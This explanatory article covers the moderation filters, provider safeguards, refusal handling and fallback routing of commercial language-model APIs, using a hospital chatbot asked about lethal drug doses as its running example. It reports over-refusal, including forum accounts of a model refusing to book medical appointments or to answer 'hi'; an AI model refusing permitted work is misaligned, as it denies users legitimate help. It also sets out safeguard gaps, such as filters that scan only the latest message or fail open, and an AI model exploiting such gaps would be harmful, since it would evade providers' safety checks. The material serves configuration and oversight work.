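# Safety and moderation settings in commercial language-model APIs, and why behaviour changes between model versions

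## What happens between a request and an answer

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Most organisations that put one into a product rent access to a model that a provider runs. They use it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their own models this way, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service.

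The provider supplies the model with several protections against harmful use, only some of which the customer can adjust. Because of its training, the model also tends to decline certain requests, and the customer's own software adds further checks. Any of these can cause a dangerous or uselessly cautious answer, and the remedy depends on which one did.

A nurse might ask a hospital's chatbot, which runs on a rented model, what dose of a common heart drug would kill an adult. The question is routine on a ward because staff have to recognise an overdose, but someone planning suicide could use the same words, and the text alone does not show who is asking. Askell and Carlsmith work through a very similar case in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The nurse's question can pass through six layers.

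| Layer | Who controls it | What it can do | What the nurse may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application's own checks | The hospital | Score, block, or reply from a script | A message the hospital wrote |
| Input filter | The provider runs it, the hospital adjusts it | Score or block the question | The hospital's message for blocked questions |
| Provider safeguard | The provider | Delay, block, or reroute to another model | A pause, a notice, or another model's answer |
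| System prompt and model | The hospital writes the prompt, the provider trains the model | Answer, answer in part, or refuse in text | Ordinary sentences |
| Output filter | The provider runs it, the hospital adjusts it | Score or block the answer | An answer that stops partway, or none |
| Account-level enforcement | The provider, and the hospital for its own users | Warn, suspend or ban | An error, whatever the question |

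This order is simplified, because provider safeguards also run while the model is generating its answer, and not every product has every layer. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* uses four broader layers: the model, the platform's safety system, the application, and what users learn about the system's limits.

### Before the question reaches the model

The hospital's software handles the question first. It can require a staff login, limit message length, or give prewritten answers to certain questions. If someone asks about lethal doses, the software might reply with the number of the poisons line without sending the question to the model.

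The hospital can also send the text to a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories, and decide what to do with the result. OpenAI offers one that scores text for various harms, with separate scores for an intention to self-harm and for instructions on how to do it. It doesn't block text, and OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy. The hospital could allow high-scoring text from a nurse who has logged in, but send text with the same score from its public website to a human reviewer.

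The input filter runs next. A filter is a classifier outside the model that scores or blocks prompts and responses, and the customer can adjust it. It may measure how likely the content is to be harmful (probability) and how bad the harm would be (severity). Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* gives friendly insults as an example of high probability with low severity, and medical or historical discussion that mentions violence as an example of the reverse. The nurse's question looks more like the medical example, because it is probably innocent but could lead to a death if it is not.

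The threshold is the score or level at which a filter acts. Suppose the filter rates the nurse's question "medium". A threshold of "medium" blocks the question, while a threshold of "high" lets it through. Blocking this nurse would be a false positive, an alarm over harmless content. A false negative is a miss, such as passing the same question from a suicidal visitor who claims to be a nurse. Lowering the threshold to block more of these visitors will usually block more nurses too. Over-refusal is the broader term for refusing or blocking a legitimate request, whichever layer is responsible.

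When the input filter blocks a question, the model generates nothing. The nurse sees whatever message the hospital's developers wrote for this case, or possibly a blank screen if they didn't write one. Google recommends a friendly message explaining that the application could not fulfil the request under its content guidelines.

A provider safeguard is a classifier or enforcement rule that the provider runs and the customer cannot turn off. Google, for instance, keeps protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons permanently on. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer, which normally appears on screen as the model writes it, while it runs further checks. If the checks fail, the nurse sees no answer. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about such a check does not by itself mean the user has broken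 the company's policies.

Anthropic also lets customers set up a fallback, which sends a blocked request to another, usually less capable, model. The nurse then gets an answer, though not from the model the hospital chose. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life-sciences work can trigger these safeguards. A question about a heart drug would probably pass because it has little to do with biological weapons, but a hospital toxicologist's question about how a nerve agent acts on the body might be blocked.

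### The system prompt and the model

If nothing has stopped the question, it reaches the model with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the hospital's developers write and the application sends with each conversation. OpenAI calls this prompt a developer message, because it reserves the word "system" for its own messages. It trains its models to rank instructions by where they come from. In its *Model Spec*, a public statement of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks its own fixed rules first, then rules that it can vary through system messages, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally defaults that context can override. The nurse can ask for more detail, but she should not be able to override a hospital instruction to avoid the subject.

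The hospital may not know every instruction the model receives, because OpenAI may insert system messages that developers do not see. The ranking comes from the October 2025 version of the document, which OpenAI revised in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the ranking.

How much the system prompt matters is clearest in the case that Askell and Carlsmith discuss. A user tells the model that she is a nurse and will sometimes ask about medications and potential overdoses. The model cannot check this. What it should do depends on the setting:

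| System prompt | Intended response |
|---|---|
| None | Share the information clearly, perhaps with a caution about medication thresholds |
| Treat every user as an anonymous member of the public, whatever they claim | Be more cautious, and probably decline |
| The assistant works with intensive-care teams | Be more willing to share the information |
| Customer service or coding for a non-medical business | Hesitate, and suggest that better resources exist |
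| A general assistant | Lean towards sharing, perhaps with safety and mental-health messaging |

Askell and Carlsmith explain the liberal treatment of requests with no system prompt by reasoning that the sender is probably a developer testing the model, and that vulnerable people are less likely to encounter those answers. A hospital chatbot could fall under the intensive-care row or the anonymous-public row, depending on whether it runs on ward tablets or on the hospital's website.

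All of this describes how Anthropic intends Claude to behave. Askell and Carlsmith caution that training is difficult and that the model's behaviour may not match the document, so the hospital would have to put the question to its own system to find out how it responds.

If the model declines to answer, the nurse might read an apology and a suggestion to call the pharmacy. The hospital's software receives the refusal as text, in the same form as any other answer.

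### After the model has written an answer

The output filter applies the same kind of classifier to the model's answer, so it can catch a harmful answer to a question that looked harmless. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure sends a streamed answer in segments and stops when the filter detects content over the threshold. The nurse might read two sentences about toxic levels and then nothing more. OpenAI's moderation scores, by contrast, arrive only after the whole answer has been generated. An application that relies on them must either hold the text back or let the nurse read it before the score arrives.

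Even a refusal can trigger the output filter. OpenAI notes that a safety-aware response may still be flagged if it discusses harmful content. If the model declines a question and adds advice on suicide prevention, an application that blocks every flagged answer could discard that advice and leave a person at risk with a generic error. A filter can also fail to run. On Azure, if the filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, and the only sign is an error note in the response data.

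Account-level enforcement is based on patterns of requests over time. When an organisation repeatedly sends requests that OpenAI classes as high-risk, the company returns an error and emails a warning, and if the requests continue, it cuts off access to the model. The hospital can send a safety identifier with each request, a stable, hashed ID for an end user, so that OpenAI can direct enforcement at that user. Without one, OpenAI may temporarily revoke the whole organisation's access over cybersecurity misuse, in which case every ward would lose the chatbot because of one account.

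A single question about a heart drug is unlikely to lead that far. The hospital can also do its own enforcement. Microsoft advises developers to consider blocking people who repeatedly trigger the safety systems, and to offer an appeal where appropriate.

### Refusing and blocking

A refusal and a block can look much alike to the nurse, since she gets no answer either way, but they are separate faults for the hospital. In a refusal, the model declines in ordinary text because of how the provider trained it. A block happens when a filter or provider safeguard stops a prompt or response.

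Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the filters as a barrier against harmful output and adds that "they don't directly influence the model's behavior". When one of these filters blocks a response, it clears the text and gives the model no feedback. The model therefore does not become more careful after a block, or more forthcoming when the hospital loosens the filter. The hospital needs a different system prompt or model if the model is declining the nurse's question, but needs to look at the threshold if the input filter is blocking it.

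A new system prompt changes what the model writes, and therefore the text that the output filter scores, but it doesn't change the filter's threshold.

The term "refusal" makes the diagnosis harder. Anthropic's API uses it to label a block by its classifiers. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes the model's own refusals as a separate type that arrives as standard text, but an Anthropic billing guide describes both kinds as arriving under the "refusal" label. The label alone is therefore not a reliable way for developers to tell them apart.

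In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) reported setting the violence and self-harm filters to their lowest level of blocking. The system still apologised and declined to help book medical appointments. One respondent blamed a built-in safety layer that customers cannot configure. A Microsoft moderator suggested trying an older model, since the newer one seemed more restrictive. Mujtaba reportedly fixed the problem by moving the deployment to another region. This is one user's report with no controlled comparison, but it shows a customer adjusting filters without knowing whether they were at fault. Nobody in the thread established which layer had produced the apology. Earlier the same month, Xinyu He (2026) reported on the same forum that a working deployment had begun to refuse even the message "hi", with no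 change to the code or the system prompt.

### What a model name leaves out

Providers identify models by snapshot or alias. A snapshot is a model version with a fixed identifier, often a date. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists the snapshot "omni-moderation-2024-09-26" and the alias "omni-moderation-latest" for its moderation classifier. If a hospital calls an alias, the provider may switch it to a different model without the hospital changing its code.

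Choosing a snapshot fixes the model, but much of the rest can still change. OpenAI reserves the right to change its enforcement criteria as usage evolves or new models appear. Anthropic sets safeguards for each model individually. Google ties its adjustable filters to the model version. It does not update the filter for a model already on the market, but it may supply a different one with the next model. A hospital that upgrades to a new model and keeps its old settings may therefore get a different filter too.

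The customer can also change the protections without changing the model. On Microsoft's platform, a customer can build an agent, a system that lets the model use tools such as a drug database. If the customer gives the agent its own filters, Microsoft applies those instead of the model's filters.

The safety behaviour a user sees therefore depends on the whole configuration on a given date, not only on which model is used. Two hospitals can use the same model while one hospital's system answers a nurse's question and the other's refuses it. To repeat a test six months later, either hospital will need a record of the model snapshot, the system prompt, the filter settings, the application's own checks, any fallback model and the date of the test.

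## Filters the customer can set

The four main providers have very different default filtering. Microsoft blocks harmful prompts and answers. Google leaves its adjustable filters off for current models. Amazon runs a filter only after the customer has built one and named it in the request. OpenAI supplies moderation scores on request but leaves any blocking to the customer's own software.

The providers also use the same words for opposite settings. At Amazon, "high" blocks the most content, while at Microsoft it blocks the least of any setting except "off". A team moving an application from one cloud to another therefore can't copy its settings by name. The model developers Mistral and Cohere also offer safety modes that work through the prompt, whereas these four designs all use classifiers outside the model.

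### Google: one model family, two sets of rules

Developers can use Google's Gemini models through the Gemini API or through Agent Platform, Google Cloud's AI service. The two have similar filters with different rules, so the same setting may have different effects on each.

According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety filters. Each filter rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. The customer picks a threshold for each category. The setting `block_only_high` blocks text rated high, `block_medium_and_above` blocks text rated medium or high, and `block_low_and_above` blocks everything except text rated negligible. A fourth setting, `off`, turns the filter off. Google AI Studio, a website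 where developers try out prompts, labels the three blocking levels "Block few", "Block some" and "Block most".

The application sends these settings with its request. If it leaves out a category, Google applies the default, which is off for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google says this is because the models are safe on their own, and advises customers to change the settings only if their application consistently needs it. A hospital chatbot on a current Gemini model therefore relies on the model's training, Google's fixed protections and the hospital's own checks until a developer turns on an adjustable filter.

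The Gemini API filters content by how likely it is to be unsafe, not by how severe it is. Google gives the examples "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, though a customer might consider the second more severe. If the first is rated more likely to be unsafe, no threshold will block only the second.

When a filter blocks the input or the answer, the whole request fails with an HTTP 400 error, the standard web code for a rejected request, and Google returns none of the blocked text. The error includes a code for the reason. `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist` all mean that Google blocked the input, but `safety` doesn't show whether the nurse's question or the model's reply caused the block. The software has to check the reason code because a programming mistake can also produce a 400 error. If the answer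 was streaming, the error arrives as an event in the stream.

Google Cloud has the same four harm categories, plus a separate jailbreak classifier that is off by default. Google scores content in each harm category for both probability and severity, and offers two methods for using the scores. The PROBABILITY method uses only the probability score, while the SEVERITY method uses both scores and blocks if either one reaches the threshold. At any given threshold, SEVERITY therefore blocks everything PROBABILITY would, and sometimes more.

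Google publishes sample ratings for one response. The last two columns below show the result of applying each method to those ratings at `block_low_and_above`, the strictest threshold.

| Category | Probability | Severity | PROBABILITY method | SEVERITY method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Negligible (0.11) | Low (0.28) | Passes | Blocks |
| Dangerous content | High (0.95) | Medium (0.43) | Blocks | Blocks |
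| Harassment | Negligible (0.11) | Negligible (0.19) | Passes | Passes |
| Sexually explicit | Negligible (0.23) | Negligible (0.09) | Passes | Passes |

The methods give different results for hate speech. Its probability is negligible, so the PROBABILITY method allows it, but its severity is low, which is enough for the SEVERITY method to block it. In Google's sample the dangerous-content filter blocked the response anyway, so the choice of method would change the outcome only for a customer that had turned that filter off. At the next higher threshold, `block_medium_and_above`, the two methods give the same result in every row.

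The choice of method can matter much more in a hospital. If an accurate answer about lethal doses scores low for probability and high for severity, PROBABILITY would block it only at the strictest threshold, while SEVERITY would block it at all three. To let the answer through under SEVERITY, the hospital would have to turn the filter off or change the method.

Another of Google's samples shows how little it takes to trigger the strictest threshold, `block_low_and_above`. The system prompt tells the model to be as mean as possible, and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. With all four filters at that threshold, the sample output shows a block for harassment. Both harassment ratings are medium, so the reply would have passed at `block_only_high`.

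Google's samples label a severity score of 0.28 "low" for hate speech but 0.22 "medium" for harassment. Either the boundaries differ between categories or the samples come from different versions of the filter. In both cases, a customer who writes rules on the raw scores should set a separate cut-off for each category.

Google's documentation is inconsistent about which method applies by default. Its guide to the filters lists SEVERITY as the default, but *SafetySetting*, its reference page for programmers, lists the probability score as the default when a request names no method. An earlier edition of the guide, which listed PROBABILITY as the default for models older than Gemini 1.5, may explain the conflict. The cloud console, the web page where customers adjust settings by hand, uses only probability scores. A developer who finds a good threshold in the console and copies it into code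 may therefore get more blocking than in the console. Naming the method in every request avoids the problem.

The same guide gives two different default thresholds. Its main text lists OFF as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, and the console also starts at "Off", but a sample for sending requests over the web marks `BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE` as the default. The sample is probably out of date, since Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* also describes the default protection as the model plus the filters that customers cannot configure. A team that relied on the sample would believe its configurable filters were set to medium when they were off. Setting the threshold explicitly for every category avoids this problem.

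Customers on Google Cloud can stop the blocking in two ways. `OFF` disables it and returns no ratings. `BLOCK_NONE` also disables it but still returns ratings, so the customer can apply its own rules or see how often a filter would have acted. Google restricts access to `BLOCK_NONE`. Customers without access can still collect ratings by choosing `BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH`, but some content will be blocked.

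The two services also report blocks differently. Google Cloud describes its four harm filters as acting on the model's responses, while the jailbreak classifier acts on prompts. When a harm filter stops a response, the application receives a reply that has no text but includes the finish reason SAFETY and the ratings for each category. When the jailbreak classifier stops a prompt, the reply gives JAILBREAK as the block reason. Software that checks only for a failed request, as it could on the Gemini API, might show the nurse a blank screen.

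### Microsoft: blocking from the first request

Microsoft Foundry is the part of Azure where customers deploy models, including OpenAI's. Customers set its filters with a guardrail, a named collection of controls. Each control specifies a risk to detect, where to scan for it and what action to take.

Microsoft's classifiers rate the severity of the main risks in a text (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) as safe, low, medium or high, and the customer sets a threshold on that scale. The default is medium for all four categories, on both prompts and answers, so the filter blocks text rated medium or high.

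Microsoft defines these levels in detail. It rates medical and educational mentions of self-harm as safe, and personal experiences, including those of people seeking professional help, as low. It rates requests for advice on how to self-harm as medium, and requests for methods of suicide as high. The nurse's question about a lethal dose could be rated safe or high, depending on whether the classifier treats it as medical information or as a search for a method.

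A hospital might choose the strictest threshold to protect patients, and so block messages from some of the people it most wants to help. Microsoft's examples of low severity include a message from someone who has lost a friend to suicide, is having thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. The default setting should let that message reach the model. The strictest setting would block it, and the sender would see an error unless the hospital had written a response for this case.

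The default filter could also block a history teacher's question about the Holocaust. Microsoft lists history among the safe contexts for mentions of violence, but it also rates historical references to genocide as medium severity, even when the text doesn't endorse genocide.

Microsoft's overview of guardrails labels the severity thresholds the wrong way round. A "low" threshold blocks the most, because it flags content at low severity and above, but the overview labels it "least restrictive". It labels "high" the "most restrictive", although that threshold flags only the most severe content. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* correctly describes the setting that blocks low, medium and high severity as the strictest. Under the heading "Start restrictive, then relax", Microsoft tells customers to begin with higher severity thresholds and adjust downward, which would mean starting with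 the loosest filter and tightening it. Before approving a Microsoft configuration, a reviewer should check which severity levels it blocks and ignore the words "restrictive" and "permissive".

All customers can move the threshold between low, medium and high. They need Microsoft's approval to turn a harm filter off or set it to annotate only, which reports the rating without blocking. In its guide to the older Foundry portal, Microsoft limits applications for this approval to "managed customers" and adds that it isn't currently possible to become one. While that restriction lasts, a new customer can loosen the harm filters only to the point where they still block high-severity content. Microsoft can also return ratings for text that passes, so a hospital could count how much of its traffic scores low or medium before it moves a threshold.

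A guardrail can include several other checks, and customers can turn many of them on or off without approval. By default, Microsoft turns on the checks for jailbreak attempts and for known copyrighted text and public source code in answers. It leaves off the checks for personal information, for answers that don't match their source documents, and for indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the model will process. The developer of a hospital chatbot that summarises emails or web pages would need to turn on the check for indirect attacks. Microsoft can scan a document only if its text is in the user's input or is returned by a tool. For documents inside a prompt, Microsoft also asks developers to mark where the document begins and ends.

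Default filter settings for image models can differ from those for text. Microsoft uses the same medium default for Azure OpenAI's image generators as for text, with extra checks for matters such as depictions of public figures. For image models that customers deploy through its serverless service, where Microsoft manages the computing capacity, the default is low, which blocks more than medium. Microsoft warns that content filtering is not available for some types of model on that service.

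When an application uses Microsoft's standard chat format, the input harm filters scan only the latest user message, although the model also receives earlier ones. If someone names a drug in one message and then asks, "How much would it take?" in the next, the input filters have little to detect. The output filters may still catch a harmful answer.

For agents, Microsoft can scan tool calls (the action and data the agent proposes to send to a tool) and tool responses (what the tool returns), as well as the user's input and the final output. Scanning of tool calls and tool responses is in preview. In one of Microsoft's examples, a model's violence filter is set to high, but the agent using the model has its own guardrail, with violence set to low and no violence control for tools. The agent's guardrail replaces the model's, so Microsoft scans the user's question and the final answer at the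 low threshold and does not scan tool calls or responses for violence.

An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its model. Some preview controls work for models but have no effect on agents, even when the guardrail includes them. Agents also can't use the annotate action, so a team that wants to see what a filter would do before letting it block can test it on a model, within the approval rules, but not on an agent.

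If Microsoft's filter blocks a prompt, the request fails with an HTTP 400 error and the code `content_filter`. If it blocks an answer, the response looks successful but gives `content_filter` as the finish reason. That response usually contains no text, although it may occasionally include part of a long answer. When an application requests several answers at once, the filter may remove one and leave the others. Software that checks only whether the request succeeded will miss blocked answers.

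Customers can also change the guardrail for a single request by naming another in the request's header, which carries instructions for the server. The hospital could use this to set different thresholds for ward tablets and its public website on the same deployment. Because the deployment's guardrail may not be the one that handled a particular question, the hospital should log the name it sent. The override does not work for requests that include images, which get the default guardrail.

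Microsoft estimates that scanning adds 50 to 100 milliseconds at each scan point, so an agent that uses all four points once might take 200 to 400 milliseconds longer, and more if it makes several tool calls.

Large organisations can set minimum guardrails for many teams at once. Microsoft lets the owner of an Azure subscription, or someone with the Resource Policy Contributor role, create a policy for the whole subscription or for one group of resources. The policy can exempt particular deployments, such as a test system. A new policy may take 30 minutes to appear, and the results follow once a scan has finished. Staff can then see which deployments violate the policy and open their settings to fix them. Because someone has to make each fix, the existence of a policy is weak evidence that every deployment follows it. Microsoft describes these policies as covering model deployments, and an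 agent's guardrail replaces the one on its model, so a reviewer should check agents separately.

### Amazon: a filter the customer builds

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers models through Bedrock. Its filters, Bedrock Guardrails, apply when the customer includes a guardrail's ID and version in a request to a model. Customers can also send text to a guardrail without calling a model, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The hospital could check a patient's message this way before deciding whether a model should answer it.

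The six categories are hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. AWS's reference page for programmers, *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, lists all six as valid settings, but its text describes only the first four and refers to "four harmful categories".

Bedrock's classifier rates each text as NONE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH in every category. The rating measures how likely the text is to belong to the category, not how bad the harm would be. The customer sets a filter strength using the same four words, and a higher strength blocks text at lower confidence. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, LOW strength blocks only HIGH-confidence detections, MEDIUM strength blocks MEDIUM and HIGH, and HIGH strength blocks LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH.

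Any one category's filter can block a statement. AWS gives the example of a statement that rates HIGH for hate, LOW for insults, NONE for sexual content and MEDIUM for violence. A hate filter at any strength other than NONE would block it. If the customer turned the hate filter off, a violence filter at MEDIUM or an insults filter at HIGH would still block it.

The settings at the three providers line up like this:

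| How much the filter blocks | Amazon strength | Google threshold | Microsoft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most | HIGH | Block low and above | Low |
| Middle | MEDIUM | Block medium and above | Medium |
| Least | LOW | Block only high | High |
| Nothing | NONE | Off | Off, with approval |

Settings in the same row can still give different results, because Bedrock's scale measures confidence and Microsoft's measures severity. Suppose a text probably isn't about suicide but would be very dangerous if it were. Bedrock might rate it LOW for confidence and let it pass at MEDIUM strength, while Microsoft's filter might rate it high severity and block it at the medium threshold. Customers who switch between the two providers therefore need to test their settings again, even if they have translated the labels correctly.

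Each Bedrock category has separate strength settings for prompts and answers. The hospital could be lenient with questions, since staff ask alarming ones for good reasons, and stricter with what the model writes. Customers who configure a category in code must supply both values, because the programming interface has no default. The web console does have defaults. Turbot, which sells software for managing cloud settings, lists them in *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings* as MEDIUM for both prompts and answers in the five harm categories, and HIGH for prompts in the prompt-attack category. Because Turbot is a third party, a customer should confirm these values in the console.

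The customer also chooses an action for each direction. BLOCK replaces the text with a message, and NONE lets the text through but reports the detection in the trace, a record that comes back with the response. This differs from a strength of NONE, which means no filtering. Another setting turns off evaluation in one direction, in which case AWS doesn't charge for it and no result appears. For a trial run, the hospital would set the strength it was considering and choose NONE as the action. Unlike Microsoft, AWS doesn't say that customers need its approval for detection without blocking.

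When Bedrock blocks a prompt or response, the user sees a message that the customer wrote or the default wording. AWS requires every guardrail to have at least one filter and messages for blocked prompts and responses. Because these messages can look like a model's refusal, developers should check the trace before concluding that the model declined.

If the hospital has turned on invocation logging in Bedrock, AWS also records blocked content in the hospital's logs in plain text. Those logs could include messages from patients in crisis, so the hospital would need to restrict access to the logs or turn logging off.

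A prompt often contains more than the user's words, such as the system prompt, earlier messages and search results. AWS lets developers tag the user's part so that the guardrail evaluates only that. This could keep a passage from a toxicology manual from triggering the filter whenever the chatbot looks up an overdose, but it also means the guardrail won't check retrieved documents for harmful content. The console doesn't support tags, so a test there won't reproduce the behaviour of an application that uses them.

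Customers also choose between two tiers, Classic and Standard. AWS describes Standard as better at interpreting context and handling altered text such as typing errors, with support for up to 60 languages (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025). Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers for the four harm categories on eight languages, and warns that quality may vary in others. AWS later extended the Standard tier to harmful content inside code and added detection of prompt leakage, in which an answer reveals the system prompt (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases*, 2025).

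These descriptions come from the vendor and give no error rates. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* says a customer can stay on its current tier for consistency and move when it is ready. The Standard tier also uses cross-Region inference, which lets AWS process a request outside the region where the customer sent it. A hospital with rules about where patient data may go should check whether they allow this before switching.

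### OpenAI: scores without a block

OpenAI's moderation tool leaves the most work to the customer. A developer can send text to the moderation endpoint, a separate address for classification, or request moderation results along with a generated answer, in which case OpenAI adds a moderation object to the response. Neither method stops the model from generating.

OpenAI's moderation classifier covers harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It divides several of these further, for instance separating threats from other harassment, and sexual content involving minors from other sexual content. For each category, it returns a score and a yes-or-no flag. The customer writes a rule in its own software for acting on these results, rather than choosing among low, medium and high settings.

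Such a rule can use information that the provider's filter doesn't have, such as who is logged in or which ward the tablet belongs to. It also makes the hospital responsible for the whole block, including the message to the user and what happens if the moderation request fails. If the rule depends on an exact score, the hospital should call a moderation snapshot instead of the alias.

The inline scores arrive only after a streamed answer has ended. To act earlier, the hospital can send the nurse's question to the separate endpoint first and call the model only after the scores come back, but this delays the answer.

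The inline check can flag a careful refusal. It also doesn't cover the tool schemas that the application sends, which describe what each tool does and what information it needs. Developers normally write these themselves, so the risk is small. If an application builds them from text that outsiders can edit, the developer should send that text to the moderation endpoint separately.

The same OpenAI model can come with different filtering depending on where the customer buys it. On Azure, Microsoft's default guardrail blocks medium-severity content without any setup by the customer. Through OpenAI's own API, a high moderation score blocks nothing unless the customer's software acts on it, though OpenAI's own safeguards still apply.

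### The designs side by side

The table covers only the filters that customers can adjust. Google's two services have separate columns because they differ in what they measure and in how they report a block.

| | Gemini API | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Categories** | Harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit, dangerous content, jailbreak | The same four harms, with a separate jailbreak classifier | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm, with optional checks such as jailbreak | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attack | Harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual, violence, with subdivisions |
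| **What the scale measures** | Probability | Probability alone, or probability and severity | Severity | Confidence, a form of probability | A score for each category |
| **Default** | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later | Blocks medium and high severity | No guardrail until the customer builds one; strengths required in code | No scores until the customer asks for them |
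| **What it scans** | Input and answer | Answers for the four harms, prompts for jailbreaks | Latest user message and answer; for agents, also tool calls and responses | Prompt and answer, each with its own strength | Text sent to the endpoint, or the request and answer without tool schemas |
| **Detection without blocking** | Not among the thresholds | `BLOCK_NONE`, restricted | Annotate only, with approval for the four harms; not for agents | Action set to NONE | Always |
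| **What a block returns** | HTTP 400 error with a reason code | Empty answer with finish reason SAFETY, or a block reason for a jailbreak prompt | HTTP 400 error for a prompt; finish reason `content_filter` for an answer | The customer's message or AWS's default wording | No block; the customer's software decides |

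## Safeguards the provider sets, and how they appear in a response

Even if a hospital turns off every adjustable filter, the provider's own classifiers and enforcement rules still apply. Anthropic mostly applies these to one request at a time and reports each block in the response. OpenAI also tracks patterns of requests over days, and can cut off one user or a whole organisation. Most of Anthropic's blocks don't arrive as errors, so a developer who checks only for errors will miss them. A developer who treats every error as temporary may also keep resending requests that count against the account.

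### Anthropic: a block that looks like a success

Anthropic runs blocking classifiers on its Fable models, the most capable it sells to the general public, and on recent models in its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku lines. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. If a nurse asks a chatbot built on one of these models to summarise a paper, a passage in the paper about producing a toxin could cause a block even though her request was harmless, and a developer who checks only what she typed won't find the cause.

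Anthropic's API returns a block with HTTP status 200, the web code for success. The `stop_reason` field, which records why the output ended, marks the block as a "refusal". Monitoring that counts failed requests will record the block as a success. Batch processing also lists a blocked item as "succeeded".

A second field, `stop_details`, gives a category and a short explanation. The wording of the explanation can change, so software should display it and not base rules on it. The category can be empty when the block fits none of the named areas, so code should check `stop_reason` first and treat the category as extra information.

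| Category | What it covers | Legitimate work it can catch | Charge if nothing was written |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware, exploit development and similar | Defensive security work | No |
| `bio` | Dangerous laboratory methods and similar | Life-sciences research | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with building competing AI models | Ordinary machine learning | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its answer | Forms with a "reasoning" field | Yes |
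| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | Various | No |

Anthropic charges for early blocks in three categories to make probing the safeguards at scale more expensive. It chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them, and it may change the list. If a block in any category comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text already written. Every blocked request also counts against the customer's rate limits, which cap how much the customer can send in a given time.

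At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text), a 400-token question costs less than half a cent. If an agent sends 200,000 tokens of documents with each request, each blocked attempt would cost about $2 before any caching discount, so a retry loop could become expensive.

The `reasoning_extraction` category is probably the easiest for an ordinary application to trigger by accident. A hospital's developers might ask for a "reasoning" field in each answer so that a pharmacist can check it. Anthropic lists such fields among the common causes, along with scratchpad sections and requests for the model's private notes. The request may be in a system prompt or tool description that a nurse using the application never sees. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developers have to change the prompt. They can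 ask for a brief explanation or the supporting evidence instead, or read the summary of the model's thinking that the API supplies separately.

### How fallback works

Anthropic's own apps switch to another model automatically after most blocks. On the API, the developer has to turn this on:

1. The application adds a `fallbacks` setting to its request, with a header that enables this beta feature. The value `"default"` lets Anthropic choose the next model according to the category of the block. The developer can instead name up to three models, in order, from a list that Anthropic permits.
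2. If a classifier blocks the request, the API runs it on the fallback model. For Fable models, Anthropic currently uses Opus 5 for biology and for AI development, and the older Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity.
3. The fallback model has safeguards of its own. If it also blocks the request, the API tries the next model on the developer's list. If they all do, the application receives the last block.
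4. The response identifies the model that answered.
5. For about an hour, the API sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model, provided they also include the `fallbacks` setting.

The default saves the developer from maintaining a list, but Anthropic can change which model it recommends. A hospital that has to approve each model before staff use it would do better to name one it has tested. When a developer names models, the API rejects the request at the start if any model on the list lacks a feature the request uses.

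Only a classifier's block triggers fallback, not an overloaded server or a model refusal in ordinary text. If the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the application gets the original block, with a `recommended_model` field that suggests where to send the request next. The hospital therefore needs enough capacity on the fallback model for its busiest hours.

Three parts of the response show which models handled the request. The top-level `model` field names the model that produced the answer. A content block of type `fallback` marks where one model took over from another and gives the category. The `usage.iterations` list records every attempt, with attempts by a fallback model entered as `fallback_message`. Such an entry also appears when every model has blocked the request, so Anthropic recommends checking `stop_reason` as well. If there is a `fallback_message` entry and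 the stop reason is anything other than "refusal", a fallback model answered.

Routing to the fallback model for an hour, which Anthropic calls sticky routing, avoids paying for attempts that would predictably fail. To do this, Anthropic stores the model's name and a hash of the conversation so far (a code computed from the text), but not the messages. If a nurse's first question is blocked, her next one, about the staff rota, may also go to Opus. That reply has no `fallback` block, because no model declined the question. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so the conversation could return to Fable at any point and answer quality could change again.

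What happens after a block also depends on whether the application streams the answer. If a block interrupts a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen. The `model` field at the start of the stream still names the original model, so the software has to check later records to identify the fallback model. Without streaming, the API discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts again.

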